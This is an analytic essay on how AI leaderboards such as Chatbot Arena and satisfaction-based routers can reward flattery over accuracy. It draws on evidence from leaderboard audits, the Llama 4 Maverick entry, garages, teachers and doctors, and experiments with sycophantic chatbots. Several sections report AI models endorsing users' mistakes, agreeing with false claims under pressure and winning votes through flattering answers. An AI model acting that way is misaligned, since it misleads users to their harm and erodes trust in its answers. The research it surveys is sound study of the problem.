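The software developer Simon Willison (2025) argued in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that Arena's first reply ignored the incentive that selective publication creates. He wanted each score to include a note on how many versions the provider had tried and how they performed. Singh and colleagues went further, asking Arena to publish every score permanently and limit each provider to, for example, three versions at a time.

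Arena didn't adopt either proposal in full. Its April 2026 rules, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still let providers test several versions and receive the results privately. If a model was tested before its release, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes come in. The new votes correct for a version scoring well by luck, but providers can still choose the version that appeals most to voters.

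### Who gets the data

Providers also receive data from private tests. An earlier version of LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* gave a provider that tested an unreleased model the model's rating and samples of up to 20% of the votes. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google had received 19.2% of all Arena's data and OpenAI 20.4%. On some days, one of these companies' models appeared in up to 34% of comparisons, while the highest figure for the small company Reka was 3.3%. Arena said it shows the best models more often to give users a better experience, and that the largest companies often have several of them.

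Part of the dispute over data was about what counts as an open model. Arena objected to a claim that open models received only 8.8% of the data and put the figure at 40.9%. Singh and colleagues' 8.8% figure covered only fully open-source models. Adding models whose trained parameters anyone can download raises their estimate to 38.6%, close to Arena's.

To measure how much the data helps, they trained a model on different mixtures of examples, keeping the total amount of training fixed. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on the ArenaHard test from 23.5% to 49.9%, but gains on other tasks were small. Arena pointed out that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses an AI judge instead of human voters, so the result doesn't show that a model would gain as much on the real leaderboard. It does suggest that a provider can train a model to suit a particular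 audience's taste without making it much better at anything else.

Singh and several colleagues worked at Cohere, an AI company that competes on the leaderboard, and they say their experience submitting models prompted the study. This is a reason to read their conclusions with care, but Arena has confirmed that it allows private testing of several versions.

### The Llama 4 entry

The best-known case of a selected entry is Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which reached second place on Arena in early April 2025. Many users were puzzled, because the model they were using seemed no better than others ranked below it. The press report *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* explains that Meta had entered a slightly different version, "optimized for conversationality".

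In an example from Surge AI, a competitor of Arena, someone asked this version for the time, and it replied with bullet points, bold text and emojis but never gave a simple answer. Surge AI also reviewed 500 votes from the leaderboard and disagreed with 52% of them. That figure is weak evidence of how often wrong answers win, because Surge AI made the judgements itself and benefits from doubts about Arena. Some of its examples are more convincing, such as a vote for an answer that invented a detail about *The Wizard of Oz*.

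Under Arena's 2026 rules, a provider that wants a score for a model before its public release must confirm in writing that it will release the identical model. If the released version differs, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until it can test that version.

The labelling rule protects users from choosing a model based on another model's score, but it may also expose them to more flattery if voters reward it. In 2025, Meta could win votes with a chatty version and give the public a plainer one. A provider that wants the higher score must now release the chatty version to everyone.

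### Copies as lottery tickets

A provider can benefit from luck even without private tests, by publicly entering several near-identical models. In *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) studied when this helps the provider. They note that Arena's first-ranked model beat the twentieth in only 58% of votes, a lead of about 56 points. When models are this closely rated, chance has a large effect on their order.

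Each copy of a model receives its own votes and therefore has its own chance of a lucky score. Hays and colleagues call this the "lottery ticket" effect. If n providers each enter one equally good model, each has a 1/n chance of coming first. If one of them enters k copies, its chance rises to

k / (k + n − 1).

With 20 providers, entering five copies of a model raises a provider's chance of winning from 5% to 21%. A new copy also changes the competition for every other model, which could help or hurt the provider, but they proved that this effect becomes small as votes accumulate. A provider whose model has a realistic but uncertain chance of winning therefore gains by adding a copy if there are enough models and votes.

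In simulations based on Arena's scores from 1 January 2026, one extra copy moved some models up seven places or more. The gains were larger in categories such as coding, where each pair of models had 30 votes or fewer. A router that scores each kind of prompt separately also has fewer votes for each kind, so luck has more influence on its scores.

Under their remedy, You-Rank-We-Rank, each provider ranks its own models. The leaderboard calculates scores from the votes as usual, then caps each model's score at the lowest score among the models its provider ranked above it.

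Suppose a provider enters two copies, X and Y, and ranks X first.

| Score from votes, X | Score from votes, Y | Final score, X | Final score, Y | Provider's best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1525 | 1510 | 1525 | 1510 | 1525 |
| 1510 | 1525 | 1510 | 1510 | 1510 |

Because the provider must name its favourite before seeing the votes, adding Y gives it no second chance at a high score. Its best score is always X's, as it would have been without Y. The leaderboard doesn't have to identify copies, which is useful because providers could easily disguise them.

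Hays and colleagues proved that a provider can gain very little by departing from the strategy of entering each of its distinct models once. The limit on this gain is proportional to 1/√s, where s is the number of votes for each pair of models, so quadrupling the votes halves the limit. If providers rank their models correctly, the method also never increases the largest error in the scores.

Providers may not rank their models correctly, though. A provider might have a strong private model and a slightly weaker open one that could win a separate table for open models. If the provider ranks the private model first, an unlucky score for that model would lower the open model's standing, so the provider may put the open model first instead. Applying the correction separately within each table removes this incentive. A provider may also not know which of its models is better, so another variant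 ignores the provider's ranking wherever the votes already separate two models clearly.

The proofs assume that every vote is an honest judgement and that whatever makes users vote for a model counts as quality. You-Rank-We-Rank therefore still rewards flattery, although it removes the reward for luck. A provider with an accurate model and a flattering one can rank the flattering one first, and that model will keep its score.

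### How few votes separate the leaders

The same narrow margins make a leaderboard sensitive to fake or careless votes. When two models are nearly equal, one point on Arena's scale corresponds to about one vote in 700. In late November 2026, the leading model was seven points ahead and had 4,255 votes. It would have lost its lead if about 40 of those votes, roughly 1%, had gone the other way. The full text leaderboard was based on millions of votes, but most compared other models and did little to stabilize a newcomer's score.

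If a router sends all its traffic to the top-ranked model, those 40 votes could decide where every request goes. A router that treated models within the margin of error as equal would make so few votes much less valuable, and would also reduce the reward for copies and lucky versions.

The way an organiser combines results also affects how hard a ranking is to rig. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) studied multi-task tests, where a developer can cheat by training on a task's questions. On a set of 24 tasks, a typical model would need to cheat on 22 to reach first place if the ranking used average win rates, but only on 13 if it used average scores. The study treats each task as a voter, so these numbers don't apply to votes by users, but a router's designer could test different rules in the same way.

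### When the rated companies pay

Arena's income is another possible source of bias. In September 2025, the company began selling detailed evaluations to AI companies and other businesses. In *$100M in eight months*, Arena's chief executive, Angelopoulos, wrote that annualised revenue had passed $100 million within eight months of the launch. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reported that revenue had more than tripled since December and depends on how much customers use the service. Investors valued the company at $3.1 billion in October 2026, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

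Credit-rating agencies have a similar conflict of interest, because bond issuers pay for their own ratings. An issuer can also ask several agencies for ratings and publish only the most favourable, a practice called ratings shopping. This inflates published ratings even if every agency is honest. If three agencies make independent, unbiased errors that are typically one grade in size, the best of their three ratings will on average be about 0.85 grades too high. The inflation grows with disagreement among the agencies, so it is greatest for bonds that are hard to assess.

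Private testing on Arena resembles a bond issuer's search for the most generous rating agency, except that an AI provider tries several versions of its product on one set of raters and looks for the version they like best. Selecting for votes changes what the provider's users get, whereas choosing a different agency doesn't change the bond. It also has a more lasting effect on the score, because new votes remove the part that came from luck but keep the part that comes from the voters' taste.

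Arena also differs from a credit rating agency in ways that count in its favour. An agency's ratings are its own opinions, so it can please a customer by being lenient, whereas Arena's scores come from users who don't know which models they are comparing. Arena has published its ranking code and part of its data, which would make it harder to favour a customer unnoticed. Once a test of a released model has begun, Arena doesn't let anyone stop it, so a provider can't suppress a bad result. When LMArena launched the paid service, it promised to evaluate all models by the same method regardless of commercial interest.

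Singh and colleagues' data ended before Arena began selling evaluations, so their audit can't show whether paying customers get better scores. Even if they don't, payment could affect the models, because a developer that buys a detailed analysis of what voters like can train its next model accordingly, while one that can't afford the analysis has to guess. Arena offers flexible prices to nonprofit institutions and developers of open models, which should reduce this advantage.

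When a company with a high credit rating defaults on its bonds, everyone can see that the rating was wrong. AI answers often lack this safeguard.

### Honest votes for flattering answers

All the audits above check for misconduct in how ratings were produced, such as a hotel owner posing as a guest, a seller paying for praise, or a provider hiding its unsuccessful entries. Once an auditor finds the problem, the remedy is usually clear. The site can delete the fake review, and the leaderboard can publish the missing scores or collect new votes.

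An audit would find no manipulation in a vote for a flattering answer if a real user asked a question, compared two anonymous answers and chose the one they preferred without being paid to. Deleting the vote would overrule the user's judgement, which is what a satisfaction rating is supposed to measure. If the organiser deleted every vote for a wrong answer, the models would be ranked by accuracy instead of satisfaction.

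Rules against review fraud make a similar distinction. Under the Federal Trade Commission guidelines that Alabama Public Radio described, a review by an owner, a relative, a competitor or a paid reviewer counted as false advertising. Encouraging real customers to write reviews was a grey area for owners. A provider that makes its model compliment users more is further from fraud than an owner who does this, because it has only changed its product to suit its customers.

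Better fraud detection could encourage flattery. A provider that can no longer gain from fake votes, copies or hidden tests has more reason to seek a few points by pleasing voters. It also has more reason to improve accuracy, but only where voters can recognise it.

Organisers can still reduce the influence of honest votes without treating them as fraudulent. Arena, for example, adjusts scores for an answer's style. To adjust for flattery, organisers would first have to measure it, and the method Mayzlin and colleagues used on hotels suggests a way. Researchers could show the same medical answers to patients and to doctors, who are better at spotting mistakes. Suppose one model wins 58% of the patients' votes and 50% of the doctors', while another wins 51% and 50%. The first model's gap is 7 points larger, so it has some quality that appeals to patients but not to doctors. That quality might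 be flattery or plain language, and someone would have to read the answers to find out.

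## Studies of experts judged by their clients

Researchers can more easily compare what clients like with what is correct when the expert is human, because garages, universities and hospitals keep records of both. The comparison is most useful where the honest answer may be unwelcome, as when a mechanic has to fail a car or a doctor has to refuse to prescribe a drug. Clients reward worse work in some of these markets and better work in others.

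### Emissions tests and the garage next door

Many US states require regular emissions tests and license private garages to do them. The driver chooses the garage and wants a pass, while the pollution from a wrongly passed car mostly harms other people. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests from 11,423 testing stations in New York State between 2007 and 2010. The state fixes the price of a test, so stations can attract drivers by being lenient but not by charging less. A loyal customer may also bring in repair work worth far more than the test. Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same station the next year.

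Nobody records which passes are fraudulent, so the researchers inferred leniency from pass rates. They compared cars of the same make, model, age and mileage in the same area to see whether they passed more often at stations with more rivals nearby. Each extra station within 0.2 miles raised the pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points. Since 93% of cars passed anyway, that increase equals roughly one in 80 of the cars that would otherwise have failed.

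Areas with many stations may differ in other ways, so Bennett and his co-authors looked at stations that test only their owner's vehicles, such as police cars or a power company's vans. Competition shouldn't affect these stations because they have no customers to lose, and their pass rates didn't rise with the number of stations nearby.

A quirk in the rules provides better evidence of cheating. A mechanic can erase a car's stored fault codes shortly before a test, but this also resets several indicators, which stay unset until someone has driven the car for a while. The rules allow two unset indicators on cars from model years 1996 to 2000 and only one on newer cars, so the trick works better on older cars. An extra rival nearby raised the pass rate of the older cars by 0.25 percentage points and had practically no effect on the newer ones, which is hard to explain without cheating.

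Leniency increased with each rival up to about the sixth, though the first probably had the largest effect. New stations responded to rivals about four times as strongly as established ones. Owners of luxury cars, who seldom switch garages, got no extra leniency where there were more rivals. Bennett and colleagues caution that they can't prove causation, because station owners choose where to open.

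Applying this to AI is an inference, and it holds only if providers can tell which answer a user wants and gain by keeping that user. A router that ranks only by satisfaction would strengthen the pressure to please users by preventing providers from competing on price, much as New York's fixed fee does. It would also switch users between models automatically, so a provider could lose the traffic even of users who would never have looked for another model. New York punished some of the cheating, revoking 66 licences and suspending 109 in 2010, but an agreeable AI answer usually breaks no rule.

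A driver with a fraudulent pass knows roughly what the garage has done and benefits from it, but an AI user who gets a flattering answer may not know that it is wrong and is often harmed by the mistake. Students often don't reward honest work, even though they also bear the consequences themselves.

### Popular teachers and later results

Comparing teachers by their students' results is usually unreliable, because good students may pick good teachers. The US Air Force Academy removes this problem by assigning students to professors at random. Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, used its records to study introductory calculus. All the professors taught the same syllabus, set the same exam and divided the marking by question, so none could mark their own class generously. Every student, including those who had learned little calculus, then had to take more advanced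 courses in mathematics and engineering.

The researchers ranked the professors by how their students did in the calculus exam and again by how those students did in later courses, then compared each ranking with the students' ratings. The rank correlation with ratings, where 1 means the same order, was 0.36 for calculus results and −0.31 for later results. Professors whose students did better in later courses therefore tended to have lower ratings. The professor whose students did worst in later courses had the sixth-best ratings.

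The differences between professors were modest. A professor one standard deviation better than average on either measure raised students' marks on it by about 5% of a standard deviation. The evidence that professors who raise calculus results lower later ones is weaker than the rankings suggest, since the direct estimate of that relationship could easily be zero. The evidence linking higher ratings to worse later results is stronger. The relationship was negative for all six rating questions that Carrell and West report, though only three were significant at the usual 5% level.

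They suggest that some professors taught closely to the exam, which they had seen in advance, while others taught a broader course that helped students more later. But students of a poor calculus teacher may also have worked harder afterwards to make up for a bad mark. Random assignment rules out differences between the students, but it can't show which of a professor's habits led to the high ratings.

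Bocconi University in Milan provided a similar natural experiment by randomly assigning students who entered in 1998 to classes in their compulsory courses. Braga, Paccagnella and Pellizzari (2011), in *Evaluating students’ evaluations of professors*, found that teachers whose students did better in later courses got worse ratings. A teacher one standard deviation more effective by this measure scored about half a standard deviation lower on overall teaching quality, enough to drop from the middle of the ratings to the 31st percentile. Teachers whose students did well in the course itself got better ratings, but this result is harder to interpret than the Air Force Academy's because Bocconi's teachers usually marked their own students' papers. Braga and colleagues' 2014 article also reports a negative correlation between effectiveness and ratings.

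Their explanation is that good teachers make students work, and that students rate how the course felt, including the effort. Two further results support this. Students gave lower ratings when they filled in the forms on cold or rainy days, though the weather that day can't have affected a whole term's teaching. And in classes with more students who had scored well on the admission test, ratings matched teachers' effectiveness more closely, perhaps because able students mind hard work less.

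Braga and colleagues estimate that having the worst teacher instead of the best in a single course lowers a student's starting pay by €160–200 a year. But students submit their ratings before this harm appears, and few could later trace a slightly lower salary back to one course. For the same reason, an AI tutor that hands over the solution might win votes against one that makes the student attempt the problem. This inference is strongest for users who want to learn, since someone who just needs the answer loses nothing by getting it.

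### Satisfied patients and their health

*The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton, Jerant and colleagues, 2012) is the best-known evidence against patient satisfaction as a measure of good care. It followed 51,946 American adults who had rated their doctors in a national survey between 2000 and 2007. Compared with the least satisfied quarter of patients, the most satisfied quarter had 12% higher odds of a hospital admission the following year and 8.8% higher health care spending. They were also 26% more likely to die during an average follow-up of nearly four years (confidence interval 5% to 53%).

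The researchers suspect that doctors please patients by agreeing to tests and treatments that do more harm than good. They adjusted for reported health, chronic diseases and earlier use of health care, and the gap in deaths grew to 44% when they left out the sickest patients. This is evidence against the explanation that very ill patients depend more on their doctors and like them better. Some people may also tend both to express satisfaction and to seek more care, whatever their doctors do.

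The same team repeated the analysis on 92,952 people, looking at deaths within two years, in *Patient Satisfaction with Clinicians and Short-Term Mortality in a US National Sample* (Jerant, Fiscella and colleagues, 2019). Satisfaction had no link with death when the researchers adjusted for age, income and similar factors. When they also adjusted for how healthy patients said they were, the most satisfied quarter had 57% higher odds of dying than the least satisfied. The link appeared only in women.

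Adjusting for self-rated health can create a false link between satisfaction and death if satisfied patients overrate their health. Suppose satisfaction has no effect on survival. Among both satisfied and dissatisfied patients, half are in good health, with a 1% risk of death, and half are in fair health, with a 3% risk, so each group has an overall risk of 2%. Dissatisfied patients describe their health correctly, but half of the satisfied patients in fair health call it good. Among patients who report good health, the risk is then 1% for the dissatisfied and 1.7% for the satisfied, so the adjusted comparison makes satisfaction look dangerous. Counting chronic diseases, as Jerant and colleagues also did, only partly reduces this problem. The restriction to women is another reason for doubt, since overtreatment should presumably harm men too. These two studies are therefore weak evidence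 that pleasing patients increases their risk of death.

Evidence about what doctors do to please patients is more convincing. Fenton and colleagues cite research in which doctors whose pay depended more on patient satisfaction were more likely to provide optional services, such as scans for recent back pain. Antibiotics for colds are a clearer example. Viruses cause most acute respiratory infections. Antibiotics don't work against viruses, but they can cause side effects and help bacteria become resistant.

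Kathryn Martinez of the Cleveland Clinic and her colleagues studied 8,437 online consultations for respiratory infections. NEJM's *Outpatient Antibiotic Prescribing Boosts Patient Satisfaction Scores, Rewarding Bad Medical Practice* (2018) reports that doctors prescribed antibiotics in 66% of the consultations, with individual doctors' rates ranging from 19% to 90%. The correlation between a doctor's prescribing rate and patient satisfaction was 0.41. WHYY's *Patients give doctors high marks for prescribing antibiotics for common sniffles* reports that patients' ratings also counted towards each doctor's overall score, which Martinez regards as an incentive to overprescribe.

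Patients weren't randomly assigned to get an antibiotic, so doctors who prescribe freely may also be friendlier or see patients with worse symptoms. *Association Between Antibiotic Receipt and Provider Rating Within a National Telemedicine Practice*, a later study of a practice that was trying to limit antibiotics, found that the odds of a five-star rating were higher after any prescription, antibiotic or not, and after longer visits. Some patients may therefore be just as happy with a harmless remedy and a proper explanation as with an antibiotic.

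Not every patient wants an antibiotic. *Are Patient Views about Antibiotics Related to Clinician Perceptions, Management and Outcome?* surveyed patients with coughs in several countries, 95% of whom were satisfied with their consultation. Going without antibiotics lowered satisfaction only among patients who had hoped for them, not among those who had merely expected them. What the doctor thought the patient wanted strongly predicted whether the patient got a prescription. This resembles Prendergast's theory of yes men, in which the adviser gains by guessing what the client already thinks.

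### Hospitals that patients like

Most hospital studies suggest the opposite. *Relationship Between Patient Satisfaction With Inpatient Care and Hospital Readmission* (Boulding et al., 2011) covered about 2,500 US hospitals that treated heart attacks, heart failure or pneumonia. It compared patient satisfaction with readmissions within 30 days, which are often a sign of poor care or a hasty discharge. The odds of readmission were 3–4% lower at hospitals at the 75th percentile of satisfaction than at those at the 25th. This difference is small, equivalent to a fall in the readmission rate from 20% to about 19.5%, but it was 1.6 to 4.9 times as large as the difference between hospitals at the same two percentiles for following treatment guidelines.

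Overall satisfaction was linked most closely to how nurses communicated, and much less to cleanliness and noise. Patients can tell whether staff listen and explain, even though they may not know which drug they need. Two survey questions asked for facts instead of opinions, such as whether the patient left with written information about symptoms to watch for.

The study has a serious timing problem. Patients answered the survey between two and 42 days after leaving hospital, so some had already been readmitted and may have rated the hospital lower for that reason. The scores also covered many kinds of patients, and the researchers couldn't match each patient's opinion to their outcome. Well-run hospitals may have both kinder nurses and better treatment. In that case, satisfaction would still help identify good hospitals, but raising it wouldn't necessarily improve anyone's health.

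Studies of heart attack patients found much the same. At 25 US hospitals between 2001 and 2006, patients were more satisfied where staff followed treatment guidelines more closely. Fewer patients died in hospital where satisfaction was higher, even after adjustment for guideline care and how ill the patients were. But 25 hospitals is a small sample, and the same doubt about well-run hospitals applies. *Mortality among patients with acute myocardial infarction* reports slightly better outcomes among patients who felt their care had centred on them, even after adjustment for the treatment they received.

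A weak positive link between satisfaction and quality would still leave many hospitals with satisfied patients and poor outcomes. California Healthline's *Patient Satisfaction Not Gauge of Hospitals' Performance* counted more than 120 hospitals with high satisfaction and above-average death rates for certain conditions, in data covering more than 4,600 hospitals. *Primer on adult patient satisfaction in perioperative settings* describes a study by Tsai and colleagues in which Medicare paid $2,698 less for major surgery at hospitals with higher satisfaction, while Fenton found that satisfied individuals spend more. Both findings can hold, because a hospital can save money by avoiding complications while a doctor spends it by agreeing to requests.

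Patients also seem to end up at better hospitals. Chandra and colleagues studied about 800,000 Medicare patients with heart attacks or heart failure. According to MDedge's *Heart of the Matter*, medical quality explained hospitals' growth better than comfort did. This is reassuring about choice in medicine but less so about ratings, because ambulance crews, family doctors and relatives help decide where a patient goes, and they may know more than the patient does. Growth may also improve quality, since staff who treat more heart attacks get more practice.

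### When satisfaction follows quality

The markets differ in who is harmed by a wrong answer, how soon the error becomes apparent and whether the client hopes for a particular answer. The last four rows of the table place AI requests on the same scale, but these placements are inferences because none of the studies involved AI.

| Request | Who pays for an error | When the error shows | What the client hopes for | What approval rewards |
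|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions test | Mostly other people | Never, for the driver | A pass | Leniency |
| Teaching | The student | In later courses | Good marks without too much work | Help with the exam |
| Antibiotic for a cold | The patient and others | Slowly or never | A prescription, in some cases | Prescribing |
| Hospital care for a heart attack | The patient | Within days or weeks | Recovery | Good care, to a modest degree |
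| AI: code that runs (inference) | The user | Within minutes | Working code | Probably accuracy |
| AI: a medical worry (inference) | The user | Days later or never | Often reassurance | Probably reassurance |
| AI: a quarrel with a friend (inference) | The user and the friend | Weeks later or never | To be in the right | Probably agreement |
| AI: tax advice (inference) | The user, or other taxpayers | Months or years later, if at all | A smaller bill | Probably the smaller bill |

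No study varied these conditions one at a time, so it isn't clear how much each matters. The cough survey suggests that the client's hopes matter a good deal, because only patients who had hoped for antibiotics minded going without. The teaching studies suggest that it isn't enough for clients to bear the harm themselves if it comes late. In New York, a test that was harder to fake seems to have removed the effect of competition, although drivers of newer cars presumably wanted a pass just as much.

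User ratings are safest to rely on for code, but only for faults that stop it from running. A security hole may go unnoticed for years, and pointing it out might annoy a user who wanted to finish the job.

Ratings can favor the worse model on medical worries even if users rate the answer after they learn the truth. Suppose one worry in 100 is serious. A model that always reassures is right 99 times, while one that catches the serious case but also sends ten healthy people to the doctor is right 90 times. A thumbs up or down counts every error equally, so the first model would win, although missing a serious illness is far worse than a needless appointment.

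When a user asks about a quarrel with a friend, bad advice also harms the friend, who doesn't rate the answer. Tax advice can resemble the emissions test, because a user who claims a deduction the law doesn't allow is better off if the tax office never notices. If it does notice, the user pays, and may by then have forgotten which model gave the advice.

The favorable findings from hospitals also apply less well to AI because of when the ratings were collected. Those patients rated their care at least two days after going home, when many could already tell whether they were recovering. A person who asked an AI model about chest pain and rated the answer immediately would be rating its explanation and tone, before knowing whether the advice helped.

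## Experiments with flattering and accurate AI answers

Researchers can instruct an AI model to flatter one group of people and not another, then compare the ratings. These experiments resemble routing more closely than records from garages or hospitals do, because people rate AI answers and are randomly assigned to receive flattering or non-flattering ones. Other researchers have trained models to win approval and checked how the models' answers changed.

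### Advice that takes the user's side

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) first measured how often 11 AI models take the user's side. It used 2,000 Reddit posts about personal conflicts in which other users had judged the writer to be in the wrong. On average, the models endorsed the writer's behaviour in 51% of cases.

They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people, having registered their analysis plans in advance. In two, people imagined themselves in one of these conflicts and read a single reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a flattering or a critical model over eight rounds of live chat. An earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reported two of the three experiments, with 1,604 people.

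After the live chats, people who had talked to the flattering model rated themselves 25% more "in the right" than the others did, and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The differences were larger for the imagined conflicts. People also thought more highly of the model that had misled them. In the live chats, they rated its answers 9% higher in quality and were 13% more willing to return to it with similar questions. Trust was 6–9% higher across the experiments that measured it this way.

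For a router, the quality score matters most. In the live chats, the flattering model scored 0.46 points higher on a seven-point scale. The margin of error implies that individual scores typically differed from the average by about 1.4 points. If one user of each model were picked at random, the flattering model's user would give the higher score about 59% of the time. This is only a rough estimate of how the two models would do in a pairwise vote, because no participant saw both.

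A friendly, human-sounding style made no significant difference to how right people felt or how they rated quality. Flattering answers had an advantage because they endorsed the user, so rewriting every answer in the same tone before people vote would probably leave much of that advantage in place.

Cheng and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the comparison. It tested flattery against criticism, with no neutral version, because people often read "neutral" replies as mild approval. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) points out that affirming and challenging a user may each have their own effects. The 59% could therefore reflect a dislike of criticism as much as a liking for flattery, and flattery might win by less against a balanced answer.

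*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compared flattering chatbots with ones that challenged people's political views. In three experiments with 3,285 people, participants consistently preferred the flattering chatbots and chose to talk to them. Short conversations with the flattering chatbots made people's views more extreme and more certain, while conversations with the challenging ones made them less so.

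People saw the flattering chatbots as unbiased and the challenging ones as highly biased. This suggests that a router wouldn't gain much by asking users to rate fairness instead of satisfaction, at least on politics. A more hopeful result is that people enjoyed the conversations because of the validation, not the one-sided facts, which made their views more extreme. A model might therefore keep much of its appeal by warmly acknowledging a user's view while giving the facts on both sides.

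### Flattery beyond the usual amount

Most AI models are already fairly agreeable. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) tested whether more flattery would win more approval, using four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One had instructions to put accuracy before agreement while staying respectful, another to be supportive and criticise gently, and a third to agree even at the expense of the facts. The fourth had no special instructions.

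All four versions did about equally well on neutral general-knowledge questions but differed widely when a simulated user kept insisting on a wrong answer. The accuracy-first version still gave the right answer 82% of the time at the end, compared with 60% for the version without instructions, 45% for the supportive one and 9% for the one told to agree.

Two hundred people then each discussed policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, with one of the four versions. The accuracy-first version scored 3.76 out of 5 for satisfaction, and the version without instructions scored 4.41. After adjustment, that gap is about 16% of the scale's range. The gap in quality scores in Cheng and colleagues' live chats was about 8% of the range.

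But neither flattering version scored significantly higher than the one without instructions, which already agreed with users' stated opinions 72–80% of the time on standard tests. Approval may therefore level off at roughly the amount of agreement ordinary models offer now. If so, a satisfaction router would reduce traffic to an unusually frank model without pushing the others to flatter more. However, the study had only about 50 people per version, so it could easily have missed a gain as large as the gaps between the leading models on Arena.

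The study doesn't show that people prefer wrong answers. Naveed and Fain measured accuracy and satisfaction in separate tasks, and the policy questions had no right answer. Their instructions also changed both the model's manner and its willingness to disagree, so users may have disliked how it disagreed rather than the disagreement itself.

Some people object to flattery when they notice it. According to *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), some ChatGPT users felt its feedback became meaningless once they realised it would validate any position. Others were glad of the validation and said it had helped them. If flattery lowers ratings when users notice it but raises them when they don't, a router would favour models whose flattery is hard to spot.

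### What votes have rewarded

The first detailed evidence on votes came from Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from a dataset in which paid workers had chosen the more helpful answer in each pair. They had GPT-4 label how the two answers differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and whether they matched the user's views. They then used a statistical model to estimate how much each feature affected the workers' choices.

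No feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the features with the largest effects, but truthfulness helped too. Together, the features predicted 71% of the choices in pairs left out of the model's training, about as well as a much larger AI system trained on the same votes.

The study couldn't separate flattery from deserved agreement, because a user's view is often correct. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used an AI grader to judge whether the user's claim was valid and then how far each answer agreed with it. The grader matched the majority of three human judges on 92% of 299 test cases. The paper applied it to votes from Arena, the dataset of paid workers and Community Alignment, a project that collected choices from people in five countries.

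| Source of votes | Winner was more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Winner was less agreeable | More agreeable answer's win rate, ties excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid workers | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

The last column follows from the others and covers all agreement, including agreement that the user deserved. When Arena users made valid factual claims, the more agreeable answer won 14.2 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one, as one would hope.

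The worrying cases are moral and interpersonal claims that the grader judged wrong. For these, the gap on Arena was 23.4 points, so the more agreeable answer won at least 62% of the votes in which the two answers differed, and about 74% if ties were as common as in Arena's votes overall. In Community Alignment, the gap for these claims was −2.3 points, so people slightly preferred the less agreeable answer.

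Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the way people are asked explains some of this difference. Arena voters may pick the answer they personally like, while participants in a study of values may judge more like assessors. A router learns from people who rate answers as Arena voters do. Arena's gap also grew from 7.8 points for the least consequential claims to 16.3 for the most consequential, so users don't seem to become warier of agreement when more depends on the answer.

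### How Arena adjusts for style

Voters also like long, well-formatted answers, and Arena has measured how much. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes the method. Arena adds a term for style to the Bradley-Terry formula, so that

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_A − θ_B + γz)).

Here z is the difference in style between the two answers and γ is the weight that voters give it. For length, z starts as the difference between the two lengths divided by their sum, so a 20-token difference counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520. The fitting procedure estimates γ together with the models' scores θ, and the leaderboard ranks models by θ alone.

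The weight was 0.249 for length and no more than 0.031 for lists, headers or bold text. If length is measured in standard deviations, the usual meaning of the "normalised" values LMSYS used, an answer one standard deviation longer wins 56% of votes against an equally strong model. Suppose model A wins 55% of its votes against B but always writes answers that much longer. Subtracting the part due to length lowers A's expected win rate to about 49%.

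Adjusting the rankings for both length and formatting lowered Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, and raised Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th.

In April 2025, LMArena extended the method to emojis and tone. Its *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* reports that very cheerful answers beat neutral ones in 64% of votes and slightly negative ones in 78%. But most of that advantage disappeared in the full formula, which also included length and emojis. A very positive tone had a weight of 0.029, compared with 0.238 for length, and emojis had practically no effect. The cheerful models were probably often strong ones that also wrote long answers. The experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick and Grok-3 still fell in the adjusted ranking, while Claude 3.7 rose.

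Voters didn't always prefer cheerful answers. Arena's *Sentiment Control* notes that very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some users had asked the chatbot to make fun of them.

The adjustment reduces the reward for a flattering tone, but not for endorsing a user's mistake in a neutral tone. It may also remove credit for some real quality, since an explanation that includes all its steps is both longer and more useful. Unadjusted scores predict votes better, so a router operator who cares only about user satisfaction would have no reason to adjust them.

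### Flattery against correctness

Sharma and colleagues also compared flattering answers directly with truthful ones. For each of 266 common misconceptions, they generated two kinds of answer to a user who believed it. One explained why the user was wrong, and the other, selected from 4,096 attempts as the most convincing, agreed with the user. Paid workers without internet access usually preferred the correction, though less often when the misconception was harder to recognise.

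These workers didn't hold the mistaken beliefs, and people who do would probably choose the correction less often. But few real answers are as carefully chosen to persuade as the ones in this experiment.

Corrections seem to do much better when they include an explanation. Sharma and colleagues ran the same test on a preference model, an AI system trained partly on human votes to predict which answer people will like. The model rated the flattering answer above a correction without an explanation for 95% of the misconceptions. A correction with an explanation usually rated higher than the flattering answer, but the flattering answer still won 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. An accurate provider could therefore gain approval by explaining its corrections better, without changing its factual claims.

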